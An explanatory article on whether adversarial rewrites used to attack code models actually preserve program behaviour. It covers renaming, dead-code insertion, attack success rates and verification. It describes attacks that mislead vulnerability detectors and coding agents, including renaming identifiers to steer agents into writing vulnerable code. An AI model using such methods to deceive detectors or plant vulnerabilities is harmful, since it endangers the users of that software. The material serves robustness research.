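# Checking that adversarial program transformations preserve program semantics

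## What it means for a rewrite to preserve a program's behaviour

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and answers a question about it. In vulnerability detection, the model labels a function vulnerable or safe. In clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of code do the same job. In summarisation, it writes a short English description of a function, or sometimes just a name for it. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) reviews 45 studies of how robust such models are. The models it lists include networks trained on code for a single task, such as code2vec; models pre-trained on large bodies of code and then fine-tuned, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5; and general-purpose large language models.

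Researchers test these models by taking a program for which the model gave the right answer, applying a rewrite, and asking the model again. A rewrite is a change to the source code that is meant to leave the program's behaviour as it was. Most papers call this a semantics-preserving transformation. The test is adversarial when the researchers search through many possible rewrites for one that makes the model's answer wrong.

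This method is useful because nobody needs to work out the right answer for the new program, which should be the same as for the old one. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. A common example is testing a sine routine by checking that sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, which doesn't require knowing either value. That equality is a theorem, but somebody has to establish that a rewritten program has the same right answer as the original.

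### The adversarial test and its success rate

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, which reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. Given a short method that sorts an array of integers, code2vec predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. They then renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, so that the comparison

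```java
if (array[j] > array[j+1])
```

became

```java
if (ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1])
```

with the same substitution everywhere else in the method. The name of a local variable has no effect on what a Java method computes, so the method still sorts. The prediction changed to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%.

Code2vec is small and old by present standards, but researchers now apply the same test to newer models. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) extends it to agents that work on a whole repository over many turns. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rewrote entire codebases and asked agents to find a vulnerability and produce an input that triggers it. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex tool, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code and 36.8%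 on average after a single kind of rewrite.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of the model's originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, attacked a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities in C functions. The model classified 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions correctly, and the attack turned 98.88% of those 1,742 answers wrong. Summarisation has no single right answer, so for that task Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the new summary no longer shares any four-word sequence with the reference summary, as measured by a BLEU-4 score of zero.

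An attack success rate (ASR) of 98.88% measures how easily the model is fooled only to the extent that the rewritten programs still do what the originals did. If a rewrite has broken the program or repaired the vulnerability, the model's changed answer may well be correct. Some studies therefore report both the raw ASR and a confirmed ASR, which counts only the successes whose rewrites passed a stated check.

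### The same behaviour, as seen by whom

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, call two functions functionally equivalent when they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. To make the hidden choice in this definition visible, write obs(P, x) for everything that an observer records when program P runs on input x. Then P and P′ are equivalent when

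obs(P, x) = obs(P′, x) for every input x.

Whoever writes the definition chooses what obs includes. For ordinary software, a sensible choice is the program's output, its return values, the exceptions it throws, whether it terminates, and any change it makes to outside state such as files. A rewrite is then valid if the new program compiles wherever the original did and has the same observable behaviour on every input.

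That list leaves out running time, usually without harm. Maveli and colleagues point out that mergesort and insertion sort pass the same tests, although insertion sort is much slower on long lists. Cryptographic code is an exception because an attacker may be able to work out a secret key from how long an operation takes.

Printed output causes more trouble in practice. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) requires the rewritten program to behave as the original did, but includes inserting print statements among its eight semantics-preserving rewrites. A program that prints an extra line has a different output. The choice can be defended on the grounds that log messages are not part of what a function is for, but it affects the results. Of the eight rewrites, inserting print statements reduced the performance of code2seq, another model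 that predicts method names, the most. It lowered the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 10.2 points from 41.4 when the attack optimised the inserted text. A reader who counts printed output as behaviour would have to exclude that result.

Machine code offers a smaller and cleaner case. Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, who tested models that compare compiled binaries, note that the instructions `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both set the register `rax` to zero but differ in their potential side effects. The difference lies in the processor's flags, single bits that record facts about the latest arithmetic result. Consider this sequence:

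```
cmp rbx, rcx
mov rax, 0
je  equal
```

The first line compares two registers and sets the zero flag if they are equal, and the last line jumps if the zero flag is set. The `mov` in between does not change the flags. If `xor rax, rax` replaces it, the program always jumps, because the result of the `xor` is always zero and so the zero flag is always set. The replacement is safe if no later instruction reads the flags before another one overwrites them, and compilers often make it.

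Whether a rewrite preserves behaviour also depends on how much code one compares. In Java, `n / 2` and `n >> 1` give the same result when `n` is zero or positive, but for −3 the division gives −1 and the shift gives −2. Replacing the division with the shift therefore changes the behaviour of a function that halves its argument, if the comparison covers every context in which another program might call it. The replacement doesn't change the behaviour of a complete program that never passes the function a negative number. Most benchmarks contain single functions without their callers, so it is safer to apply the stricter standard, which requires the function to behave the same in any context that could legally use it.

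### Why no procedure can decide equivalence

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Under the theorem, any property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every program. An algorithm that decided equivalence could also decide whether any program A halts on any input i. We would build a program T that runs A on i, discards the output, and returns 0, and then check whether T is equivalent to a program Z that only returns 0. The two are equivalent if A halts on i, but not if A runs forever, because then T never returns. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide halting for every program and input.

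This rules out only a universal checker. Many individual pairs of programs are easy to check, and one can also prove a rewriting rule safe once, under stated conditions, and then check only those conditions each time the rule is used. For example, replacing `a > b` with `b < a` in Java is safe when `a` and `b are plain integer variables. If both sides are method calls that print something, the swap changes the order of the printed lines, so the rule needs a condition that excludes such calls.

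CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) describes how it was built and reports that many translations considered obvious in the compiler literature were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

An alternative is to leave the rewriting tool unproved and check each result with a program that compiler researchers call a validator. Leroy argues that because equivalence is undecidable in general, a validator must return "false" whenever it cannot establish that the two programs are equivalent. It will then reject some valid rewrites, but this does little harm because one can always use the original code instead. Duan and colleagues similarly mark a rewritten loop or branch as "unverified" if their checks are inconclusive.

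That leaves testing, which means running both versions on many inputs and comparing their behaviour. Zhu and colleagues ran each project's own test suite, then generated more inputs through 48 hours of fuzzing (automatic production of test inputs) and replayed those too. They acknowledge that this procedure "does not guarantee equivalence". A finite set of inputs can always miss one on which the two versions behave differently.

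### Parses, compiles, passes tests, is equivalent

The checks that studies actually run form a ladder. At the bottom, the rewritten code parses, which means that it follows the grammar of the language. Next, it compiles, so that its types and declarations are in order as well. Above that, it passes a set of tests. At the top, it is equivalent to the original. A small Java method is enough to show how far apart the rungs are:

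```java
static int max(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose the test suite checks that `max(3, 1)` and `max(1, 3)` return 3 and that `max(2, 2)` returns 2. The table shows what happens when a rewrite replaces the condition `a > b`.

| New condition | Parses | Compiles | Passes the tests | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x > b` | yes | no | no | no |
| `a < b` | yes | yes | no | no |
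| `a - b > 0` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `b < a` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The condition `x > b` is syntactically valid, but the compiler rejects it because `x` is not declared. With `a < b`, the method compiles but returns the smaller number. The third rewrite, `a - b > 0`, is equivalent to `a > b` in ordinary arithmetic and passes all three tests, but it can give the wrong result because Java integers have 32 bits and wrap around when they overflow. If `a` is −2,147,483,648 and `b` is 1, the subtraction wraps to 2,147,483,647, a positive number, so the method returns `a`, the smaller argument.

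A rewrite that is equivalent to the original program passes every test the original passes, as long as the tests check only behaviour covered by the definition of equivalence. If the definition leaves out running time, an equivalent but slower rewrite can fail a test with a time limit.

The gap between the lowest two rungs shows up in real attacks. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, a 2026 study, 131 of the 1,434 C functions that compiled before the attack no longer compiled after renaming, so they could not be tested. The new names clashed with names that standard header files had already declared, such as `size_t` and `printf`.

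How strong a claim of equivalence a study can make depends on its data. Duan and colleagues do not claim formal equivalence because most of their benchmark programs are isolated snippets, and a function without its headers, types and callers often will not compile, let alone run. Of their three tasks, only vulnerability detection came with complete programs that they could execute.

### When the original program has no defined behaviour

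Vulnerable C code poses a difficulty that the ladder does not cover. Take this function:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[8];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    puts(buf);
}
```

The C standard defines what happens for names of up to seven characters, since `buf` has room for seven characters and the zero byte that ends a C string. A longer name makes `strcpy` write past the end of the array, which is undefined behaviour, meaning that the standard sets no requirements for what the program does. The program may crash, print the name normally, or overwrite another variable, and the result may change after a compiler update. A definition that demands the same behaviour on every input therefore has no defined behaviour to compare for these longer names, which are the inputs that make the function vulnerable.

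Compiler verification sets such runs aside. Leroy calls a program safe if none of its possible behaviours "goes wrong" on an undefined operation, and defines preservation only for safe programs, requiring every behaviour of the compiled program to be a possible behaviour of the source. The source may have behaviours that the compiled program lacks, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. The restriction to safe programs allows for optimisations that few people would call compiler bugs. For example, if a source program divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimiser that deletes unused code will delete the division, and the compiled program will no longer go wrong. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) presents CompCert's correctness theorem as allowing the compiled code either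 to match a behaviour of the source or to "improve" on it. Improving means that the compiled program produces the same events up to the point where the source went wrong, and may then behave differently.

This freedom makes the compiler writer's standard unsuitable for a vulnerability study. Adding the line `if (strlen(name) > 7) return;` at the top of `greet` preserves every defined behaviour, so a compiler writer would consider the new version an improvement. But the line also removes the overflow. A detector that switches its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" is therefore correct, yet a raw ASR would count the switch as a successful attack.

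Studies that run vulnerable code therefore define preservation by the failure itself. Duan and colleagues require the rewritten version of a vulnerable program to produce the same category of runtime failure or sanitizer report as the original. A sanitizer is a checker built into the compiled program that detects memory errors while it runs. Programs without a vulnerability must terminate normally and produce the same output. This rule is workable but coarse, because a rewrite that removed one overflow and introduced another of the same kind elsewhere could satisfy it.

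Zhu and colleagues replayed the input that crashed the original and checked that the vulnerability was still there. They also inspected 63 rewrites by hand and judged 58 of them equivalent to the original code. The other five changed how the program handles NULL, C's pointer to nothing. In the compression library c-blosc2, for example, the original code passed a missing compressor name to the string-comparison function `strcmp`, which crashed the program, while the rewritten code uses a default compressor instead.

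Zhu and colleagues count these five rewrites as preserving too, because their crash inputs are always non-empty files. Anyone who counts crashes as behaviour and compares the library's functions in any context would have to disagree. Under the CompCert standard, the five would also count as preserving, but because passing NULL to `strcmp` is undefined, which makes the fallback an improvement. The decision seems reasonable for their experiment, since the vulnerability under study survives, but it would not support a claim that all 63 rewrites left the libraries' behaviour unchanged.

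### Preserving behaviour and preserving the label

An adversarial test strictly requires only that the correct answer to the model's question (the label) stays the same. Unchanged behaviour is usually a good reason to think that the label is unchanged, but one can change without the other. Asgari and colleagues cite work by Bielik and Vechev on type inference, where the model has to state the type of a variable. Replacing `x = 5` with `x = 7` changes what the program computes, but `x` is still an integer. The change is therefore a sound test of a type-inference model, even though it is not a valid rewrite.

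A rewrite can also preserve a program's behaviour but change the correct answer for the model. For example, adding a variable that the program never uses changes the correct answer for a model that flags unused variables.

Leroy makes a similar distinction for compilers between preserving a program's behaviour and continuing to satisfy its specification. If the specification is "print a prime number", a source program that prints 7 and a compiled program that prints 11 both satisfy it, but they behave differently. Leroy notes that a guarantee tied to one specification has to be redone when the specification changes. Code models have the same problem, since a set of changed programs that is sound for type inference cannot simply be reused for clone detection, where the difference between 5 and 7 may determine whether two functions do the same job.

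### An early assumption

Yefet and colleagues allowed two kinds of rewrite in their attacks: renaming variables and adding dead code, in the form of a declaration of an unused variable. They wrote that these "can be safely applied without any semantic analysis". In their view, reordering statements requires a deeper analysis of the program to guarantee that the statements are independent.

The distinction is reasonable, because deciding whether two statements affect each other is plainly harder than replacing a name. But Yefet and colleagues took more care in their experiments than the sentence suggests. Each attack changed a single local variable or added a single declaration, and they verified that the new name did not collide with an existing variable. That check requires a modest analysis of the program's declarations to find which names are already taken at that point. They placed the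 added declaration at the end of the method, which works in the sorting example because the method returns nothing. In a Java method that ends with a `return` statement, a declaration after the `return` does not compile, because Java rejects unreachable statements.

Both rewrites are common in later work. Asgari and colleagues found renaming in 86.5% of the studies they reviewed and dead-code insertion in 64.5%, and they distinguish 15 variants of renaming and 27 of dead-code insertion. As well as local variables, the renaming variants cover object fields, methods and library functions, whose names code outside the rewritten function may also use.

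## Renaming and the conditions under which it is safe

Yefet and colleagues checked that a new name was not already taken, which guards against only one of several ways renaming can change what a program does. Developers of refactoring tools, which restructure code without changing its behaviour, ran into these problems before anyone attacked code models. *Renaming For Everyone* (Misteli, 2021) describes Rename as the most common refactoring and its leading implementations as both faulty and too restrictive.

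### Bindings and alpha-equivalence

A declaration introduces a name, as `int total = 0;` does, and a use is any other place where the program refers to that name. The scope of a declaration is the part of the program in which its name is visible. Scopes can nest, and an inner declaration can often reuse the name of an outer one. The inner declaration then hides the outer one until the inner scope ends, which programmers call shadowing. A binding is the link between a use and the declaration it refers to.

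In the lambda calculus, a small formal language of functions, λx. x + y is the function that adds y to its argument. The function λz. z + y does the same with a different parameter name, and logicians call the two alpha-equivalent. But renaming x to y gives λy. y + y, which doubles its argument, because the y that referred to something outside the function now refers to the parameter. This is capture, which happens when a rewrite makes a use of a name refer to a different declaration.

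The same idea gives a condition for ordinary programs. Write bind(P, u) for the declaration to which use u refers in program P. A renaming that turns P into P′ preserves the bindings when

bind(P′, u) = bind(P, u) for every use u,

where a declaration counts as the same if it stands in the same place, whatever its spelling. For a local variable in Java or C this is normally enough, because the spelling has no further effect once the compiler has linked each use to its declaration. To satisfy the condition, a renaming has to meet five requirements:

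1. The new name is a legal identifier and not a keyword.
2. No other declaration in the same scope already has the new name.
3. No inner declaration of the new name hides the renamed declaration at a place that uses it.
4. The renamed declaration does not hide an outer declaration of the new name at a place that uses the outer one.
5. The rewrite changes every use of the renamed declaration and nothing else.

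### Keywords and collisions

At least one working tool has failed to enforce even the rule against keywords. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used Rope, a refactoring library for Python, to try to rename fields and methods in the TextBlob source code to Python keywords. Because of a single missing check, Rope made the change in 316 of 317 attempts, and each result contained new errors that a type checker could find.

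A collision occurs when the new name is already taken in the same scope. In this Java method, renaming `h` to `w` produces two parameters called `w`, and the compiler rejects the result:

```java
static int area(int w, int h) {
    return w * h;
}
```

Python gives no such protection for ordinary variables, because an assignment to an existing name simply gives that variable a new value. Consider a function that computes an average:

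```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

Renaming `count` to `total` merges the two variables. The last line then divides `total` by itself, so `mean([2, 4])` returns 1.0 instead of 3.0. The program still parses and runs without error.

### Capture

Java allows a local variable to have the same name as a field of its class, so capture can pass the compiler there too:

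```java
class Account {
    int balance = 100;

    int after(int fee) {
        int cost = fee + 5;
        return balance - cost;
    }
}
```

For a fee of 10, `after` returns 85. If a rewrite renames `cost` to `balance`, the last line becomes `return balance - balance;`. Both uses now refer to the local variable, so the method returns 0 for every fee. The renamed declaration has captured a use of the field. Writing `this.balance - balance` would repair the method, since `this.balance` can only refer to the field.

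Capture also works in the opposite direction, when an inner declaration takes over uses of the renamed variable. This C function returns `n + 1`:

```c
int next(int n) {
    int sum = n;
    {
        int step = 1;
        sum += step;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

Renaming `sum` to `step` changes the line in the inner block to `step += step;`, which doubles the inner variable. The outer variable never changes, so the function returns `n`. A C compiler accepts this code, but a Java compiler would reject it because Java doesn't let one local variable shadow another in this way.

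Java lets an inner class have a field with the same name as a local variable outside it. In *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings*, Schäfer (2010) gives a short program in which a method stores 23 in a local variable `y` and starts a thread that prints it. The thread's class has a field `x` holding 42. When Schäfer used the Eclipse development environment to rename `y` to `x`, the program printed 42 instead of 23. Java has no syntax for referring to a local variable hidden by a field, so Eclipse should have refused the renaming. Schäfer concedes that the program is artificial, but argues that people refactor code because it is badly structured, so a tool can't assume that odd cases won't occur. This argument is stronger for an adversarial attack, which involves trying many names on many programs.

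### Methods and inheritance

For methods, preserved bindings are not enough. A subclass can override a method, that is, provide its own version of one that it inherits, and Java chooses between the versions while the program runs:

```java
class Shape {
    int sides() { return 0; }
    String label() { return sides() + " sides"; }
}

class Square extends Shape {
    int corners() { return 4; }
}
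```

Here `new Square().label()` returns "0 sides". If a rewrite renames `corners` to `sides`, the renamed method overrides the inherited one and the same call returns "4 sides". The program still compiles, and the compiler resolves the call inside `label` to the declaration in `Shape`, but at run time Java picks the version for the object's class.

Schäfer therefore also requires that every method override the same methods after the renaming as before. Schäfer rejects the alternative of comparing the sets of methods that each call might reach at run time, because those sets are undecidable and an approximation broad enough to be safe could conceal a change. The opposite mistake is to rename an overriding method without the one it overrides, so that calls fall back on the inherited version. A correct tool has to rename all the methods related by overriding together.

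### Uses that a tool cannot see

Finding every use of a name is hard when the tool has access to only part of the program. *Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2019) points out that renaming a method requires updating its callers, some of which may be in user code that is not yet available to the tool. In a benchmark of single functions, all the callers are missing.

In C and Java, a caller passes arguments by position, so renaming a parameter does not affect it. A Python caller can also pass an argument by name:

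```python
def total(amount, fee=5, **extra):
    return amount + fee

total(100, fee=2)
```

The call returns 102. Suppose a rewrite changes the parameter `fee` to `charge` inside the function but leaves the call alone. The parameter `**extra` collects any named arguments that the function doesn't recognise, so it absorbs `fee=2` and the call returns 105. Without `**extra`, Python would raise an exception at the call.

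Some uses do not appear in the source as names at all:

```python
def export(report, fmt):
    return getattr(report, "to_" + fmt)()
```

Calling `export(r, "csv")` builds the string `to_csv` and runs the method of that name. If `to_csv` is renamed, the call fails with an exception, because the text of `export` contains no reference to `to_csv` that a tool could update. Java programs can also look up fields and methods by name, through reflection. Schäfer accepts this as a limit on the guarantee, because no general method can reliably detect and adjust such lookups.

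Python also gives certain method names a fixed meaning. When a program evaluates `a < b`, Python looks for a method called `__lt__` on `a`. Oliveira and colleagues used Rope to rename an `__lt__` method to `compare`. Rope updated the declaration and the explicit references, but the comparison `mark1 < mark2` elsewhere in the program failed at run time. They also reported that Rope sometimes left calls to a renamed method unchanged, and that it missed a default argument that used a renamed class variable.

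### Which failures a compiler catches

Successful compilation proves more in some languages than in others. For Python, the last column of the table refers to translation into bytecode, which checks syntax but not whether names are declared.

| Failure | Java | C | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new name is a keyword | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Two local variables in one scope get the same name | rejected | rejected | accepted |
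| A local variable captures a use of a field or global of the same type | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| An inner local variable captures a use of an outer one | usually rejected | accepted | accepted |
| A use keeps the old name | rejected unless another declaration fits | rejected unless another declaration fits | accepted |
| A method accidentally overrides another | accepted if the signatures are compatible | does not arise | accepted |
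| A string contains the old name | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Studies of refactoring tools give some idea of how often the silent failures occur, although their counts cover many refactorings besides renaming. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 user-reported bugs in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, 14 of them in Rename Method. In 185 cases the refactored program no longer compiled. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently, which they confirmed with a test that passed on the original program and failed on the refactored one. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) cites a comparable figure of 67.2% for bugs that show up as compilation errors or tool crashes.

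These proportions may overstate how many bad refactorings a compiler would catch, because they come largely from bug reports, and people are more likely to notice and report a program that won't compile than one that returns a different number. *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* describes a search that did not rely on user reports. The tool generated small Java programs exhaustively, applied 29 refactorings to them, and used another tool to look for changes in behaviour. Out of 153,444 transformations, it identified 57 bugs that caused compilation errors and 63 that changed behaviour. Bugs that changed behaviour were slightly more common here, which is a reason not to treat the 185 to 41 split as the natural rate.

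The bugs also occur with real programs. *Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects* (2013) describes tests of Eclipse on five open-source Java programs and three C programs. Oliveira and colleagues report that these tests found 120 bugs.

Gheyi and colleagues also asked language models to detect the faults. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 93.8% of the 226 cases on its first run, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B classified 80.5% correctly. Because every case was faulty, these figures do not measure how often either model would wrongly flag a valid renaming.

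### Renaming that preserves bindings

Most refactoring tools rely on preconditions, which are tests that the program must pass before the tool changes anything. Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor (2008), in *Sound and extensible renaming for java*, found that the preconditions in existing tools were too weak in some cases and too strong in others. Java's rules for looking up names are complicated, and each new language feature can require further preconditions. Their alternative is to make the preserved binding itself the test. As Schäfer sets it out in the thesis, renaming a variable takes four steps:

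1. Check that the new declaration is possible at all, for example that the class has no field of that name already.
2. Find every name in the program that the change could affect, and record the declaration to which each one refers. A simple and safe choice is every occurrence of either the old name or the new one.
3. Change the name in the declaration.
4. For each recorded name, construct an expression that refers to the same declaration as before. If none exists, undo everything and report an error.

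In the `Account` example, the tool records that `balance` in the last line refers to the field and `cost` to the local variable. After the change, a plain `balance` at that point would refer to the local variable, so the tool writes `this.balance` for the field and `balance` for the local variable. In the thread example, it finds no expression that refers to the local variable, so it rejects the change.

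The fourth step runs name lookup backwards. Lookup takes an expression at position p and returns a declaration, while the constructed function, access, takes a declaration d and returns an expression. The tool is correct if

lookup_p(access_p(d)) = d

whenever access_p(d) exists. Schäfer derived the access function for Java systematically from the lookup rules, and for a subset of the language proved its correctness in the proof assistant Coq.

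The equation matters because a repair can itself introduce an error. In another of Schäfer's examples, a class uses the imported constant `PI` and has a field called `myPI`. Renaming the field to `PI` would capture the uses of the constant, so IntelliJ IDEA replaced them with `Math.PI`. But the class also had an integer field called `Math`. When a name could refer to either a variable or a class, Java treats it as the variable. `Math.PI` therefore referred to a member of an integer, which doesn't exist, and the program no longer compiled. The full name `java.lang.Math.PI` would have worked.

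Schäfer ran the tool on the 732 renaming cases in Eclipse's own test suite. It gave the same result as Eclipse in 452 of them and carried out 116 renamings that Eclipse is supposed to reject. Most of the remaining cases started from programs that did not compile or tested minor features that Schäfer had not implemented. In a web server of about 100,000 lines, renaming a local variable called `i` required checking 3,055 other names and took 1.5 seconds after the program had been loaded. An attack that only has to check whether a candidate name is safe can skip the repair, compare the bindings before and after the renaming, and discard any name that changes one.

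### What renaming attacks check

The published attacks use simpler rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced an early one, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. MHM picks a variable, draws possible new names at random from a large fixed collection, and uses the model's prediction and confidence to decide whether to keep a change. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, MHM protects a program's behaviour by renaming only local variables. They mention no check that the new name is unused.

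Restricting the attack to local variables avoids most trouble with callers and inheritance, but all the examples of collision and capture above involve local variables or parameters. A random name from a large collection will seldom clash with anything in a short function, but the search tries many names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) ran MHM for up to 100 rounds with 30 candidate names in each. If a name did clash, the search could still keep it, because the model's confidence does not show whether names clash.

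Yang and colleagues' own attack, ALERT, has stricter rules. It uses a pre-trained model, CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, to suggest names that fit the surrounding code, and filters out keywords and illegal identifiers. A tool built on the Tree-sitter parser then extracts the local variables that the snippet itself defines and initialises. ALERT replaces them only with names that have never occurred in the code.

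This last rule provides most of the protection of a full binding check. If the new name occurs nowhere in the snippet, no declaration there can collide with it or capture the renamed uses, and the renamed variable cannot capture an existing use. This holds even when the surrounding class is missing, because shadowing a field is harmless in a method that never mentions it. The rule excludes some harmless names but leaves an attack plenty of others to try. It does not prevent clashes with declarations or macros from C headers, the kind of clash that caused the 131 failed compilations described earlier.

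An unused name is also no help if the attack replaces the wrong tokens. In this C function, `len` is both a local variable and a field of the structure `buf`:

```c
int room(struct buf *b) {
    int len = 16;
    return len - b->len;
}
```

An attack that replaced every `len` with `size` would also change `b->len` to `b->size`. The code would then fail to compile if the structure has no `size` field, and read the wrong field if it has one. ALERT avoids this mistake by excluding variables whose names match a field name, so it doesn't have to work out what each occurrence refers to.

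With these rules, ALERT caused a CodeBERT vulnerability classifier to misclassify 53.62% of the programs it had originally classified correctly. Yang and colleagues also asked four programmers to rate whether the new names looked natural and kept the original meaning, but not whether the program still computed the same result. The argument that ALERT's renamings are valid therefore depends mostly on the rules.

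Later work has not consistently adopted these conditions. Du and colleagues require an adversarial program to be syntactically correct and to have exactly the same functionality as the original. They also describe how two other renaming attacks choose new names. ACCENT uses the similarity between the old and new names, while WIR-Random chooses names at random, starting with the variables that matter most to the model. Neither description mentions comparing scopes. The released programs may still do so, but the stated requirement is not evidence that they do.

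In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples with MHM, ALERT and two other attacks, and describe them as functionally equivalent to the originals. In the example they print, the attack renames a method from `copy` to `create`. They criticise the new name as unnatural, but whether the renaming is safe depends on which code calls `copy` and whether the class inherits a method called `create`. Their GPT-4 naturalness score doesn't measure either of these.

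Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the most thorough procedure among these studies. In *NameTrap*, they rename functions, variables and parameters in Python files to lead AI coding agents into writing vulnerable code. One coding agent does the renaming, under instructions to leave string literals, comments and control flow unchanged. Chang and colleagues keep a file only if it passes a token-by-token comparison with the original, a textual comparison in Git, a compilation check and a manual review.

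The two comparisons can show that only identifiers have changed. The compilation check catches keywords used as names and other syntax errors, but Python will compile a file in which some uses still have the old name. Leaving strings unchanged protects messages and file paths but breaks a program that looks up a renamed function by a string. If a file comes from a popular project, code elsewhere may import a function by its old name or pass an argument by its old parameter name. Of the four checks, only the manual review could catch these failures, and only if the reviewers looked beyond the renamed file.

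## Inserted code that is supposed to do nothing

Renaming changes text that a program already has. The other common rewrite adds text, and papers usually call the added text dead code. This Java method contains three quite different examples:

```java
static int half(int n) {
    if (false) { n = 0; }
    int copy = n;
    System.out.println("half");
    return n / 2;
}
```

The assignment under `if (false)` is unreachable, so it never runs. The declaration of `copy` runs, but nothing uses its value. The print statement runs and produces output, so it counts as dead code only if the output doesn't matter. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) survey published rewrites and group "Add dead code", "Add unused variable" and "Add print statement" under "Dead/bogus code", which they describe as useless statements "which do not change the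 execution". Whether that description is true depends on different conditions for each of the three.

### Code that never runs

Unreachable code is harmless only if its guard (the condition in front of it) is false on every input and evaluating the guard has no side effects. The inserted text must also not change the meaning of the surrounding program.

Inserted code never runs if its condition is the literal `false`, but that is easy to spot, so an attacker may prefer a less obvious condition. The condition `n * n < 0` is unsafe in Java because the multiplication can overflow. The square of 50,000, for example, wraps around to −1,794,967,296, and the inserted code runs. The condition `n * (n + 1) % 2 != 0` is a better choice, because the product of two consecutive integers is even and stays even when it wraps. The condition `s.length() < 0` is false for every string but throws an exception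 when `s` is null.

The position of the new code matters too. C and Java allow an `if` without braces, whose body is the single statement that follows. Suppose a C function begins by returning −1 when `p` is `NULL`, and an attack inserts an unreachable block just before the `return`:

```c
if (p == NULL)
    if (0) { int t = 0; }
    return -1;
```

The inserted block is now the body of the outer `if`, so the function returns −1 for every `p`. The inserted declaration never runs, and the code compiles.

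### Unreachable code that changes the rest of the program

Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere, whether or not the assignment ever runs. Here an attack has added the two lines that start with `if False`:

```python
limit = 10

def check(n):
    ok = n < limit
    if False:
        limit = 0
    return ok
```

Before the change, `check(5)` returned `True`. Now `limit` is a local variable that has no value when the function's first line reads it, so Python raises an `UnboundLocalError`. An unreachable `import json` causes the same error in a function that uses a global `json` module. An unreachable `yield` changes the function even more by turning it into a generator, so a call returns a generator object without running any of the body. Python compiles all three versions to bytecode without errors.

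Java's rules mostly cause compilation errors instead. The compiler rejects `while (false) { n = 0; }` because the body is unreachable. It accepts `if (false) { n = 0; }`, an exception that lets programmers switch code off with a constant, but rejects even that directly after a `return`, because the whole `if` statement is then unreachable.

Inserting an `if (false)` block can stop other code in a Java method from compiling, even though Java allows the block itself. A lambda expression, a small function written inline, may use a local variable from the surrounding method only if the variable never changes after it first gets a value. An assignment under `if (false)` counts as a change, so a lambda that compiled before may no longer compile.

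C++ has a rule about jumping past declarations. In this `switch` statement, the declaration of `tmp` comes after a `break` and never runs:

```cpp
switch (k) {
case 0:
    puts("zero");
    break;
    int tmp = 0;
case 1:
    puts("one");
}
```

A C++ compiler rejects the code because the jump to `case 1` enters the scope of `tmp` but skips its initialisation. A forward `goto` past an inserted declaration fails for the same reason. C accepts the example. Putting the declaration in its own braces fixes the C++ version, since the scope of `tmp` then ends before `case 1`.

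### Code that runs but whose result goes unused

Code that runs has to meet a stricter condition. Suppose an attack inserts code C at some point in a program. Let s be any state, meaning the values of all variables, objects and files, in which the original program can arrive at that point. C is harmless if, from every such s, it finishes normally, produces no output and ends in a state s′ where

s′(v) = s(v) for every v that existed before C ran.

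"Finishes normally" excludes exceptions, endless loops and jumps elsewhere. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because C could safely overwrite a variable that the program never reads again, but checking that would require analyzing all the code that follows.

An unused calculation can easily violate this condition. In this Java method, the first line of the body is the insertion:

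```java
static int mean(int total, int count) {
    int check = total / count;
    if (count == 0) return 0;
    return total / count;
}
```

The original method returned 0 when `count` was 0, but the new one throws an exception before it reaches the test. The same declaration would be harmless one line further down, after the test has handled zero, so an attack can't classify a line as safe without accounting for its position.

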